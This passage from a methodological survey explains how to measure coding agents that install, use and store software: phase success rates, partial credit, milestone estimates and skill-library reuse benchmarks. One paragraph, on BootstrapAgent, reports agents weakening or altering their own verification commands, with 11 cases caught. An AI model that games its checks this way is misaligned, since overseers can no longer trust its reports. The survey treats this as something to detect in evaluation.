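The strongest test is whether a later run can use what the agent saved. In a new session, an agent receives a different request that the stored software can handle. It has to recognise the right entry, load it and solve the task. The store should contain other software too, so that the agent has to search for the right entry. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes SkillRet, a benchmark that tests this kind of retrieval by itself on a collection of nearly 18,000 saved skills. Testers should also restore the same store before each run.

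Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the fresh-container test in *BootstrapAgent*. Their system saves three scripts and notes on past repairs instead of an image. The scripts install the software, diagnose problems and verify that it works. The saved files pass if all three scripts succeed in a new container that has only basic utilities. They passed for 197 of 212 repositories (92.9%). Four fewer repositories succeeded when the system accepted repairs made in a used container without rerunning the scripts in a new one.

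The system writes its own verification commands, so it could cheat by, for example, replacing a real test with a command that prints a version number. Fu and colleagues added a check that compares each repair with the original plan, and it caught 11 cases of weakened or altered verification. Even so, the 92.9% shows only that the saved instructions pass a small test of the project. Fu and colleagues don't claim that the software gives correct results.

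They also gave the saved files to Claude Code in new sessions with no memory of earlier work. For each project, one run had the files and one did not, and both had to pass the same verification commands. The files reduced the median time from 346 to 250 seconds. This is evidence that a new agent can benefit from stored setup work, but it isn't the strongest test, because the instructions told the agent where to find the files and it had to repeat the original verification instead of solving a new task.

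### Reuse in OpenAct

Lyu and colleagues came closer to testing the whole process. They ran 51 OpenAct queries on Qlib and AiZynthFinder, and the GPT-4 agent stored both repositories with a summary of what it had learned. They then ran the queries again with this stored material available.

| Model | Passed without the store | Passed with the store |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 58.8% |

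The gains are large, with GPT-4 passing about 18 more queries and GPT-3.5 about 21 more. Using the store GPT-4 had built, GPT-3.5 passed more queries than GPT-4 had without it, so one model's saved work can help another.

The experiment does not show that the store helps with new requests, because it used the same queries both times. Qlib needs a long configuration file, and a summary that recorded settings from the first attempt could supply much of the answer to the second. The 51 queries may also be only 17 distinct requests, each repeated with three kinds of hint.

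Some of the gain in these results may come from skipping setup and the GitHub search, and some from using the software better. To separate these effects, testers could build the store from one set of queries, then use a different set for the same repositories to compare four conditions: no store, the image alone, the notes alone, and both.

### Newer benchmarks of saved skills

Several benchmarks from 2026 do test saved material on new tasks. Most study *skills*, which are written instructions or short programs that an agent keeps for a type of job. A skill is usually much smaller than an installed repository, but it raises the same question of whether it helps later. In the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), the benchmark closest to an agent's full cycle of saving and reuse is SkillFlow-Bench, which has 166 tasks in 20 related families. The agent starts each family with an empty library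 and adds to it from experience. The benchmark records how many tasks the agent completes and how often it uses its skills.

Skills can transfer between models. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) built skill libraries with one model, froze them and gave them to another model to use on separate test tasks. In all 18 combinations, the second model did better with the library than without one, by 2.85 to 50 percentage points. It always did better still with a library built for it.

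Other results are much less favourable. The survey reports that SWE-Skills-Bench tested 49 public software skills on about 565 tasks and found an average gain of only 1.2%. Of these skills, 39 brought no improvement and three made results worse. A storage test therefore needs to compare runs with and without the store, and it should count the tasks that fail because of the saved material as well as those it fixes.

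The number of saved items is a poor substitute for such a test. In *SkillAxe* (2026), libraries of 22 and 69 skills both led to a score of 52.0% on spreadsheet tasks. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) gives more direct evidence that content matters. It split each library into halves by a score that predicted how useful each skill would be, then ran the same tasks with the same number of skills retrieved from one half or the other. The higher-scoring half produced better results in all six comparisons.

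Stored material can also go out of date. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tests web agents' saved skills after their environment has changed, and finds that the size of a skill library is a poor predictor of how well it survives the change. A Docker image protects an installed program from new package versions, but not from changes to the online data the program downloads. A stored copy of Qlib that passes today could fail in six months if its source of market prices changes format, so the storage test needs repeating for as long as users rely on the image.

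## Turning phase results into success rates

Phase checks record whether each run passed or failed each phase. A phase's success rate is the number of runs that passed it, divided by either all runs or only the runs that reached that phase. Suppose an agent finds a suitable repository in 80 of 100 runs and installs it in 60. Its setup success rate is 60% across all runs, or 75% across the runs where it had a repository to install. Both figures are correct, so a table of phase results has to state which one it gives.

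### Cumulative and conditional rates

Let N be the total number of runs and Nₖ the number that passed phases 1 to k. The *cumulative phase rate*, Nₖ/N, is the share of all runs that passed phases 1 to k. The *conditional phase rate*, Nₖ/Nₖ₋₁, is the share that passed phase k among the runs that passed every earlier phase. N₀ = N, so the two rates are equal for the first phase.

With four phases, the conditional rates multiply to the end-to-end rate:

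N₁/N₀ × N₂/N₁ × N₃/N₂ × N₄/N₃ = N₄/N₀

When the phase rates are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this follows from counting and does not assume that the phases are independent. An agent that picks a badly documented repository may be more likely to fail at setup, but the equation still holds because every rate comes from the same set of runs. Independence matters only when someone multiplies rates from separate tests.

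If no run passes setup, the conditional rate for apply is 0/0, which is undefined. Reporting it as 0% would wrongly suggest that the agent tried to use the software and failed. The end-to-end rate is still 0%. Shu and colleagues recommend publishing the counts along with the rates, which also shows readers when a rate is based on only a few runs.

The number of runs that first fail at phase k is Nₖ₋₁ − Nₖ. Each run either first fails at one phase or succeeds end to end, so these failure counts and the number of successes add up to N.

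Shu and colleagues applied these measures to simulated robots that have to leave one building, travel outdoors, enter another building and find an object inside it. Each stage starts where the robot finished the previous one, and a failed stage ends the run. Their best agent attempted 174 of these journeys. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed | Conditional rate | Cumulative rate | Runs lost |
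|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 174 | 79 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 95 |
| Travel outdoors | 79 | 63 | 79.7% | 36.2% | 16 |
| Enter the other building | 63 | 33 | 52.4% | 19.0% | 30 |
| Find the object | 33 | 7 | 21.2% | 4.0% | 26 |

Far more runs failed at leaving the first building than at any other phase, but finding the object had the lowest conditional success rate. More runs tend to fail in early phases because more runs reach them. The conditional rate is a better guide to how much an improvement would help. If the agent always found the object, its end-to-end success rate would rise from 4.0% to 19.0%. If it always left the first building, the rate would rise only to about 8.9%, assuming that the additional runs that got out then did as well as the others.

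A simpler system with the same navigation software completed 2 of the 174 journeys. It reached the last stage, finding the object, in 10 runs and succeeded in 2 of them (20.0%), close to the better agent's 21.2%. The better agent completed more journeys mainly because 33 of its runs reached that stage. Comparing conditional rates between agents needs care, however, because each rate covers only the runs in which that agent reached the stage.

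### The GitAgent results

Lyu and colleagues published a percentage for each repository and phase, but no counts. Multiplying each percentage by the number of runs gives a whole number, to within rounding.

| Repository | Runs | Search | Setup | Apply | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qlib | 40 | 31 (77.5%) | 30 (75.0%) | 27 (67.5%) | 27 (67.5%) |
| Photo restoration | 60 | 60 (100%) | 51 (85.0%) | 38 (63.3%) | 38 (63.3%) |
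| Sniffles | 15 | 15 (100%) | 15 (100%) | 15 (100%) | 15 (100%) |
| AiZynthFinder | 55 | 46 (83.6%) | 44 (80.0%) | 38 (69.1%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| All | 170 | 152 (89.4%) | 140 (82.4%) | 118 (69.4%) | 118 (69.4%) |

The published AiZynthFinder percentages don't match the number of queries the paper lists. Five runs of each of the seven listed queries would make 35 runs, but 29 passes out of 35 is 82.9% and 30 is 85.7%, so no whole number of passes gives the published 83.6%. The smallest number of runs that fits all the AiZynthFinder percentages is 55, or five runs of eleven queries. The experiment may therefore have included four queries missing from the paper's list, which would make the total 170 runs instead of 150.

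The paper's headline success rate of 69.4% could be 118 successes in 170 runs, or it could be the average of the published rates, weighted by the listed numbers of queries. It is therefore not proof that there were 170 runs.

The totals give these conditional rates:

| | Search | Setup | Apply | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the phase | 170 | 152 | 140 | 118 |
| Runs that passed it | 152 | 140 | 118 | 118 |
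| Conditional rate | 89.4% | 92.1% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Runs lost | 18 | 12 | 22 | 0 |

The apply phase lost the most runs and had the lowest conditional rate. Both remain true without the doubtful AiZynthFinder figures, with 9 runs lost at search, 10 at setup and 16 at apply. Lyu and colleagues describe search as one of the main obstacles and add that apply also has a significant effect, but in the recount apply was the bigger obstacle of the two.

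That order depends on the mix of queries. Photo restoration accounts for 13 of the 22 runs lost in apply and none of those lost in search. On Qlib and AiZynthFinder together, the agent lost 18 runs in search and 9 in apply. If all four repositories had equal weight, it would lose 9.7% of runs in search and 10.0% in apply. A difference of four runs is also weak evidence with so few queries. It is safer to conclude that the agent's weakest phase varied by repository, and was search for Qlib and AiZynthFinder but apply for photo restoration.

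The later version of the paper describes failures that fit this pattern. Lyu and colleagues found that the agent sometimes edited the photo software's broken Dockerfile instead of looking for the pull request that contained a working one. Photo restoration accounts for 9 of the 12 runs lost in setup. The agent also sometimes entered the wrong dates or file paths in Qlib's configuration file, which would cause a failure in apply.

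The store column is identical to the apply column for every repository, so it adds no information about where the agent fails. The agent may have stored its work perfectly 118 times, or the check may have been too weak to detect a bad copy.

### What the recount assumes

The counts above are reconstructions that assume every run that passed a phase had also passed all the earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues do not state whether their percentages are cumulative.

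The percentages are almost certainly not conditional on passing the previous phase. If the 75.0% for setup on Qlib referred only to the 31 runs that passed search, it would represent 23.25 runs, which is not a whole number. Multiplying the percentages as conditional rates would also give an end-to-end rate of about 38% over the 30 listed queries, far below the headline 69.4%.

Each percentage could also be the share of all runs that passed that phase, whatever happened earlier, and this reading is harder to rule out. Suppose the agent chose the wrong repository in 9 Qlib runs but installed it correctly each time, and the researchers counted those installations as setup successes. Only 21 of the 30 setup successes would then have followed a successful search, so the conditional rate for setup on Qlib would be 21/31, or 68%, instead of 97%. The published 75.0% would be the same either way.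 The end-to-end rate could also be below 69.4% if some runs that passed the last phase had failed an earlier one.

The published rates never rise from one phase to the next, as nesting requires, but rates for separate phases could show the same pattern by chance. A file with one row per run and one column per phase would show whether the rates are nested. It would be small even for thousands of runs, and readers could calculate any of the rates from it.

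### Skipped phases and second attempts

GitAgent skips setup when it loads a stored repository, so testers have to decide how to count that run. In a made-up example, 100 runs all pass search, 40 by finding a stored copy and 60 by finding a repository to install.

| Route | Runs | Passed setup | Passed apply | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | 40 | skipped | 36 | 90% |
| New installation | 60 | 45 | 36 | 60% |
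| Both | 100 | | 72 | 72% |

The setup rate is 45/60, or 75%, if testers leave out the runs that skipped setup. The apply rate over both routes is 72/85, or 84.7%. Multiplying the two gives 63.5% instead of the correct 72%, because the apply rate includes runs that skipped setup and the setup rate doesn't. Counting a skipped setup as a pass makes the product correct, but it raises the setup rate to 85%, and 40 of those 85 passes involved no installation.

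Reporting a separate success rate for each route avoids both problems. It also avoids a misleading trend in the overall success rate, which rises as an agent's store fills up and more runs take the easier route, even if the agent gets no better at installing or using software.

An agent may also return to an earlier phase. In the later version of the paper, the main agent's instructions are to repeat the apply phase if the result is close but incomplete, and to search again if the repository turns out to be unsuitable. An agent might choose vnpy for a Qlib request, discover during apply that vnpy can't train the required model, go back and choose Qlib, and finish the task. If testers score only the first search, this run fails search and passes apply. It drops out of N₁ and every later count, even though the user got the right answer.

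For success rates, it makes more sense to score the repository and installation that produced the final answer. The run above then passes every phase. Testers can separately report the share of runs that passed each phase at the first attempt, since second attempts take time and money. Any limit on time or steps should cover all attempts together.

A stricter rule sets a point after which the agent can't go back. In the robot benchmark, Shu and colleagues let their agent revise its plan up to three times within a stage. Once the agent declares the stage finished, the evaluator checks it, and a failure ends the run. GitAgent's Submit function could mark the same point. This rule makes every run easy to count, but it counts some recoveries as failures, including the switch from vnpy to Qlib.

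### Late successes after early failures

Some benchmarks let a run continue after it fails a phase. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, each a series of two to ten requests to extend one feature of a program. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent never sees the results and builds on whatever code it has written. A final test checks the whole feature.

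Early failures tended to persist. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of the stages that followed a passed stage, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that 205 of the 730 runs (28.1%) passed every stage and 208 (28.5%) passed the final test. Although these rates are almost identical, 14 runs passed the final test despite failing at least one stage, and 11 failed it despite passing every stage.

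The 11 runs show that an agent can pass each stage as it finishes it and still end with a result that doesn't work, because later changes can break earlier work. For an agent like GitAgent, a package installed during apply might damage the environment that passed the setup check. A final check of the whole task catches such faults. Checking only the last stage would not have been enough in this benchmark, where 69 of the 273 runs that passed it failed the final test.

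Wang and colleagues also report a *continuation rate*, which is how often a run passed a stage after passing all earlier ones, pooled over every stage after the first. It averaged 70.1% over the ten agents' runs. This rate is convenient when tasks have different numbers of stages, but it can hide differences between short and long tasks. Multiplying a first-stage rate of 62.7% by the continuation rate gives 44.0% for two-stage tasks, close to the 44.4% of runs that succeeded. Multiplying by it four times, for five-stage tasks, gives about 15%, but only 1.5% of runs succeeded on tasks with five or more stages.

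*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of progress to account for runs that skip stages. It tests agents on reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. To solve a challenge, the agent has to recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. The benchmark divides this work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. *Stage coverage* is the share of stages that the run reached, in any order. *Progress depth* is the share it completed in sequence from the beginning before missing one.

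| Run | Stages reached | Coverage | Depth | Found the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/8 | 4/8 | no |
| B | 1, 3, 4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | no |
| C | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4/8 | 2/8 | yes |

Runs A and C have the same coverage, but only C solved the challenge. Run C built a program that produced the flag but did not show that it understood how the original program worked. The counts Nₖ are based on depth, so they exclude run C after stage 2, and it counts as a failure in N₈. Charting the furthest stage each run reached would give run C credit for all eight stages, including those it skipped. Benkraouda and colleagues instead report the share of runs that reached each stage, separately for solved and unsolved challenges, which makes the skipped stages visible.

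Agents can rank very differently on coverage and solve rate. Across 88 challenges, Codex had the lowest solve rate of nine models, at 44.7%, but the highest average coverage, at 62.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 62.4%, but came seventh in coverage, at 56.3%. In a sample of runs the researchers read, Codex used the analysis tools well and wrote working scripts, but stopped before getting the flag.

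A missing stage doesn't always mean the agent skipped it. A language model judged the four stages that require understanding, and agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 decisions. In six of the seven disagreements, the expert gave credit and the model did not. Four of the seven came from one solved run, in which the expert credited all four stages and the model credited none. Some apparent shortcuts may therefore be ordinary solutions in which the agent didn't write down its reasoning.

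For agents that install software, coverage can expose a fault in the search check. If many runs fail search but pass setup and apply, the answer key may be rejecting good repositories, as with chemlib and ChemFormula. If so, testers should correct the key before calculating cumulative rates. If the repositories are in fact wrong, the apply check must be passing answers it should reject.

### One failure stage for each run

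Many benchmarks summarise failures by assigning each failed run to a single stage. *FDE-BENCH* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 tasks that involve configuring an application to run on a server. Each model attempted every task once, and 313 of the 952 runs failed. The software failed to build in 52 of these runs and failed to start and stay running in 110. In 97 it ran but did not behave correctly, and in 54 it behaved correctly but broke another requirement, such as a limit on container image size.

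No run appears twice, so the four counts add up to 313 and convert directly into cumulative counts. The build stage was passed by 900 runs, of which 790 also started and stayed running, 693 also behaved correctly, and 639 passed everything. Failure to start and stay running was the most common, affecting 12.2% of the runs that built successfully.

The last two stages are harder to interpret because the benchmark checks behaviour and the other requirements side by side. A run that fails both is counted only under behaviour, so the 54 failures of the other requirements are a minimum, and the true number could be as high as 151. Reversing the order of the two checks would move some failures from one column to the other.

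The same thing can happen in the apply phase when testers check correctness and tool use separately, so they should publish how many runs failed only the correctness check, only the tool-use check, and both.

You also can't tell why a run ended from the stage where it failed. Limits on steps or time stopped 103 of the 313 failed runs, including 38 in which the software had already built and kept running. Ding and colleagues record these limits separately from the failed stage, to distinguish an agent that reached a limit from one that wrongly judged its work finished, even if both failed at the same stage.

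### How partial credit works

A benchmark can also score each run on the phases it completed. OpenAct scores completeness out of 10, with up to three points each for search, setup and apply, and one for the final answer, so a run with the wrong answer can still earn 9.

The points for each phase also raise the question of whether later work counts after an early failure. If an agent installs and runs the wrong repository without errors, a judge could award it six points for setup and apply. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, a framework for testing agents on particle physics calculations, give benchmark designers a way to prevent this. They call a run's score its *reach*:

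R = (w₁c₁g₁ + w₂c₂g₂ + … + w_Mc_Mg_M) / W

M is the number of stages, wₘ is the weight of stage m, and W is the sum of the weights. The credit cₘ ranges from 0 to 1, so an almost correct result can earn part of the weight. The designer labels some stages as gates, and gₘ is 1 if the run passed every gate before stage m and 0 otherwise.

With OpenAct's weights and every phase as a gate, a run that passes search and setup but gets no credit for apply would score (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. A run that gets no credit for search would score 0, even if it installed the wrong repository correctly. A failed phase keeps its partial credit under this formula, so designers who want it to get none have to set cₘ to 0 for that phase.

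Gates suit tasks in which a later result is useless without an earlier one, and are less suitable for tasks with several independent parts. In their tests, Menzo and colleagues used only one gate, which required a readable answer file. They graded the physical quantities separately, so an error in one didn't remove the credit for another.

If every phase is a gate and receives either full credit or none, the average partial score over many runs is a weighted average of the cumulative rates. For the GitAgent results, weighting the four phases equally gives (89.4 + 82.4 + 69.4 + 69.4)/4, or about 77.6%. Leaving out the uninformative store phase raises the average to 80.4%, and putting all the weight on the last phase gives the end-to-end rate of 69.4%. The choice of weights changes the score by up to 11 percentage points for the same runs, so an average partial score means little unless the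 weights are published with it.

### Points for unfinished work

A program that cannot do the task can still earn a partial score well above zero. FDE-Bench gives a quarter of the credit for each of its four stages, and a run has to build and keep running before it can earn credit for behaviour or the other requirements. Ding and colleagues scored several simple baselines. One submitted the files unchanged and averaged 0.004 on tasks that started without a configuration but 0.418 on tasks that started with a broken one, because parts of the broken configuration already worked. Another submitted the same kind of minimal web server for every task and averaged 0.438 overall.

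None of these baselines completed any task. The weakest of the seven models had an average partial score of 0.719 and completed 52.9% of tasks. Readers who assumed that a trivial program scores 0 would greatly overestimate how far the model's partial score was above the baselines. Benchmarks that give partial credit should therefore publish the score of an agent that does nothing, which takes very little effort to measure.

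In one of Menzo and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 80 attempts at particle physics calculations with only general coding tools. Its average reach was 0.269, but it completed only 6 runs, or 7.5%. Those 6 contributed 0.075 to the average, so more than two-thirds of it came from the 74 unfinished runs. With specialised physics tools, the average rose to 0.907 and the number of completed runs to 63. The tools improved both measures, but the average alone would overstate how often the agent finished the work without them.

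Partial credit is most useful on tasks that no agent can complete. In FDE-Bench, all seven models had a success rate of zero on the same ten tasks. A partial score can still show whether one model's software starts while another's doesn't build. It can also show developers that an agent is improving before it completes its first task.

Menzo and colleagues warn that an average partial score can hide very different behaviour. Suppose two agents each make ten runs on OpenAct. Agent A completes five runs perfectly, earning 10 points each, and chooses the wrong repository in the other five, earning 0. Agent B finds the right repository and installs the software every time, but never downloads the data it needs. It earns three points for search and two of the three for setup in every run, so both agents average five points.

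| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |
| Runs that passed search | 10 × 50% = 5 | 10 |
| Runs that also passed setup | 5 | 0 |
| Runs that also passed apply | 5 | 0 |
| End-to-end success rate | 50% | 0% |

A user who can recognise a good answer will get one from half of agent A's runs and none of agent B's. A developer might still prefer to work on agent B, because a single improvement, downloading the data, could let all ten runs continue. The standard deviation of the scores is about 5.3 points for agent A and 0 for agent B, but an agent that succeeds every time could also have a standard deviation of 0. The phase counts show that agent A needs a better search and agent B needs a better setup.

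## Testing one phase alone and predicting the whole

A conditional phase rate covers only the runs that passed every earlier phase, so two agents' rates for the same phase can come from different tasks. An agent that fails early on the hard tasks never attempts their later phases, which can inflate its later-phase rates.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and two agents always choose the right repository. Agent A can install the software only for the easy tasks and uses it correctly on 90% of them. Agent B installs the software for every task, then uses it correctly on 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones.

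| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks set up | 50 | 50 |
| Hard tasks set up | 0 | 50 |
| Easy tasks finished | 45 | 45 |
| Hard tasks finished | 0 | 25 |
| Conditional apply rate | 45/50 = 90% | 70/100 = 70% |
| End-to-end rate | 45% | 70% |

Agent A has the higher apply rate, yet agent B finishes 25 more tasks. On the 50 tasks that both agents set up, their apply rates are equal at 90%. Comparing them only on those tasks removes A's misleading advantage, but it also leaves out the hard tasks, where there is no evidence of how well A would use the software.

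Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, divided 427 simulated robot tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge, putting a tomato inside and closing it again. Across eight agents, failures on a task tended to happen at the same stage, usually the first, so fewer attempts give evidence about the later stages. They also counted an attempt as reaching a stage if it failed there, even out of order. For example, an agent that drops the tomato before opening the fridge counts as reaching the second stage without passing the first. Because some attempts reach a stage without passing the one before it, multiplying the stage success rates may not give the end-to-end rate.

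### Giving every agent the same start

Testers can avoid the selection problem by starting every agent from the same correct intermediate state. To test setup, they name the repository, much as OpenAct's explicit hints do. To test the apply phase, they supply a container where the software already passes the setup check. Agents A and B would then both use the software on all 100 tasks. If A succeeded on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, its apply rate would be 60%, below B's 70%.

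A smaller intervention is to give the agent a hint that helps it past one obstacle. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, tried this on a computer security task in which an agent has to find a generated value, complete a series of other steps and then use the value. In the initial tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 5 of 15 runs. It found the value in only 6 runs and completed 5 of those. Nine of its ten failures therefore came before it found the value, and forgetting the value could explain at most one.

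Six runs are too few to show that the later steps were easy for the model, and those six may have been unusually favourable. The researchers therefore ran a larger experiment. In some runs, the agent received a hint about which network services were web services and which accepted remote logins. In others, it received an equally long message with no useful information. Across 87 matched pairs, the agent found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% of runs with the uninformative message.

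Among the runs that found the value, 86 of 88 succeeded with the hint and 56 of 57 succeeded with the uninformative message. If the hint had helped harder-to-finish runs find the value, the success rate among runs that found it should have fallen, but it barely changed. This model's high success rate after finding the value was therefore not due to selection.

The result didn't hold for a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same hint reduced the share of runs that found the value, and finding it no longer reliably led to success. A test of which phase holds an agent back therefore has to be repeated when the model changes.

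### What a supplied state leaves out

An agent that starts in the middle of a task has no earlier mistakes of its own to recover from. If testers give it a container with Qlib already installed, they can't see whether it would have chosen vnpy, noticed the problem while using it and gone back, or whether it would have failed because of a fault in its own installation.

An agent tested on a later phase alone also lacks what it would have learned in the earlier ones. An agent that has installed the photo-restoration software may know where it put the trained models and which commands failed. An agent that receives the finished container has to find this out or be told. *HospitalBench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of hospital chores, reruns a failed sub-task alone from a saved correct state and gives the agent the facts from earlier steps in one sentence. The sentence replaces the missing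 knowledge, but it may also make the sub-task easier, since the agent no longer has to pick out the relevant facts from a long record.

Rerunning only the failed sub-tasks introduces another bias. Some will pass the second time because the agent was unlucky the first time, even if the supplied state made no difference. A fairer comparison would also rerun the sub-tasks that passed. *HospitalBench* lists such a control among the experiments planned but not yet run.

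Testers can save the states an agent reached in its own successful runs, along with the record of how it got there, instead of preparing a state themselves. This preserves what the agent knew and any untidiness in its work. But each agent then starts from different states, which brings back part of the original problem. An agent's own states are better for predicting how often it will finish the whole task, while comparing two agents on one phase works better from a common prepared state.

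Some agents do worse on a phase when it is part of a longer task, even if they inherit no errors from earlier phases. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested agents on a seven-stage analysis of fruit fly videos, from tracking the flies to a statistical test of how they walk. One stage trains a model to locate 21 points on each fly's body, and the researchers scored it on separate data that didn't depend on earlier stages. Most agents passed this stage reliably when it was their only job. When Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to complete all seven stages, it passed this one in only one of three trials, and it trained its models for less time than when it did the stage alone. In the longer task, nearly half of the model files that agents submitted for this stage and one other broke the required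 format, so the researchers couldn't evaluate them.

The same study used supplied states to find out why the last stage failed. Claude Code solved the statistical test when given that stage alone, but failed it in all three trials of the whole analysis.

| Inputs to the statistical test | Claude Code trials passed |
|---|---|
| All from the agent's own earlier stages | 0 of 3 |
| Correct fly tracking, with the agent's own later stages | 0 of 3 |
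| Correct results from every earlier stage | 2 of 3 |

Correcting the tracking alone was not enough, even though no agent had passed that stage in any trial. Errors in the stages between tracking and the statistical test must also have contributed. Three trials per row are enough to locate a large problem but too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

### Why separately measured rates do not multiply

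Conditional success rates from one set of complete runs always multiply to the end-to-end rate, but rates measured by starting each phase from a supplied state may not. The product of these separate rates will be too low if the same tasks are hard in both phases.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of passing setup and a 90% chance of passing apply, and the other half are hard, with a 30% chance of passing each. Each phase then has an average pass rate of 60%, and multiplying the two averages predicts an end-to-end rate of 36%. But an easy task has an 81% chance of passing both phases and a hard one has a 9% chance, so the end-to-end rate is 45%.

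In complete runs, three-quarters of the runs that pass setup come from the easy half. Their apply rate is 75% instead of 60%, and 60% × 75% gives the correct 45%. The gap of nine percentage points is the *covariance* of the two phase rates, a measure of how closely they rise and fall together across tasks:

average of (setup × apply) = average setup × average apply + covariance

If tasks that were easy to set up were hard to use, the covariance would be negative and the product of the two phases' average success rates would be higher than the true rate. For example, if half the tasks had a 90% chance of success in setup and a 30% chance in use, and the other half had the reverse, the true rate would be 27%, but each phase would average 60%, giving a product of 36%.

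Testers who measure both phases on the same tasks can fix this by multiplying the two rates for each task and then averaging the products. In the original example, this gives (0.81 + 0.09)/2, or 45%.

That correction fails if something affects the whole run. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a sequence succeeds. Suppose the factor is favourable 10% of the time. Two phases tested separately would each succeed 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates would give 1%. But a complete run would also succeed 10% of the time, because a run that passes one phase is certain to pass the other. An agent that sometimes misreads the request at the start and works from that misreading throughout could show a weaker form of the same effect.

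Multiplying success rates can work when the steps are very similar. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs under fixed rules. Every agent receives the same strategy, and the correct input for each step is known in advance. The researchers measured the success rate on a random sample of steps and used it to predict success on the whole task. The error rate per step stayed almost the same as they added disks. Choosing, installing and using a repository are much less similar to one another than the steps of this puzzle.

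### A test on the same 57 tasks

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking the product of the phase success rates against the real end-to-end rate. In each of its 57 tasks, an agent must write code that reconstructs an image from scientific measurements, such as those from a medical scanner. In separate tests, the agent writes a plan, writes the code from a supplied correct plan, or does the whole job.

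In separate tests of planning and coding, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct plan for 29 tasks (50.9%) and passed every code test for 13 (22.8%). Multiplying these rates gives a predicted end-to-end success rate of 11.6%, but Claude solved 17 tasks (29.8%) end to end. The prediction was also too low for each of the other six models. Chen and colleagues broke down Claude's 17 successes by its results in the separate tests.

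| Separate tests passed | Tasks | Solved end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and code | 7 | 5 |
| Plan only | 22 | 8 |
| Code only | 6 | 1 |
| Neither | 22 | 3 |

Covariance explains almost none of the gap. Claude passed both separate tests on 7 of the 57 tasks (12.3%), close to the 11.6% expected from multiplying the two pass rates. The gap arises because 12 of the 17 successes came on tasks where Claude had failed at least one separate test.

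Some of those failures didn't affect the final image. For a sequence of black hole images, Claude's plan left out the recommended model of how the picture changes between frames, but the test sequence changed slowly enough that the simpler method worked. In other cases the agent corrected its own work. On a CT scan task, its code failed the separate tests over a scaling convention, but errors in the full task led it to an internally consistent version that worked.

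The separate code tests were also stricter than the end-to-end test. They required close numerical agreement with the reference code, while the end-to-end test allowed the image to be somewhat worse than the reference image. This difference alone would make the product of the phase success rates underestimate end-to-end success. However, Claude failed the end-to-end test on two of the seven tasks where it had passed both separate tests, because the parts of its program didn't fit together.

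### The milestone method

Despite these problems, multiplying phase rates is attractive when complete successes are very rare. If an agent has a 1% chance of finishing a task, testers will need 100 runs on average to see one success, and 100 runs have a 37% chance of producing none. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed estimating the rate from *milestones*, ordered subtasks that the agent is assumed to need for success. The agent starts each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, using a solution written by a person. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

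P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

Suppose the 1% task consists of two milestones, each with a 10% chance of success. A hundred complete runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. A hundred runs of each milestone reduce the standard error to about 0.43 points. These runs are shorter than complete runs, so the total cost may be similar. But the more precise estimate can still be wrong if the agent has other ways to finish the task.

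In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks where the true success rate was high enough to measure. The tasks had between two and eight milestones and included debugging a program, analysing a data file and following clues through a series of folders. GPT-4o attempted six of them and GPT-3.5 the other four. For each task, they made 100 complete runs and 100 runs of each milestone. They started each later milestone from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one, not from a human solution.

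The complete runs were graded in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer had to be right.

| | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate in complete runs | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| Average milestone estimate | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Tasks whose measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

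The method worked well when the grading enforced its assumptions. The only miss under strict grading was a task with a single success in 100 runs, so chance could explain it. Under outcome grading, the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks. Two of the seven rates outside the interval were above it by less than two percentage points, which is within the uncertainty of 100 runs. Others were far above it, such as on the folder task, where the estimate was 39.2% but the agent found the final answer in 79% of runs.

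Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimate to valid solutions that don't follow the prescribed milestones. They chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, and they expect a larger error on work such as debugging a large codebase, which an agent could sensibly start in several places. For an agent that installs software, a milestone that requires ChemFormula would exclude runs that get the right answer with chemlib.

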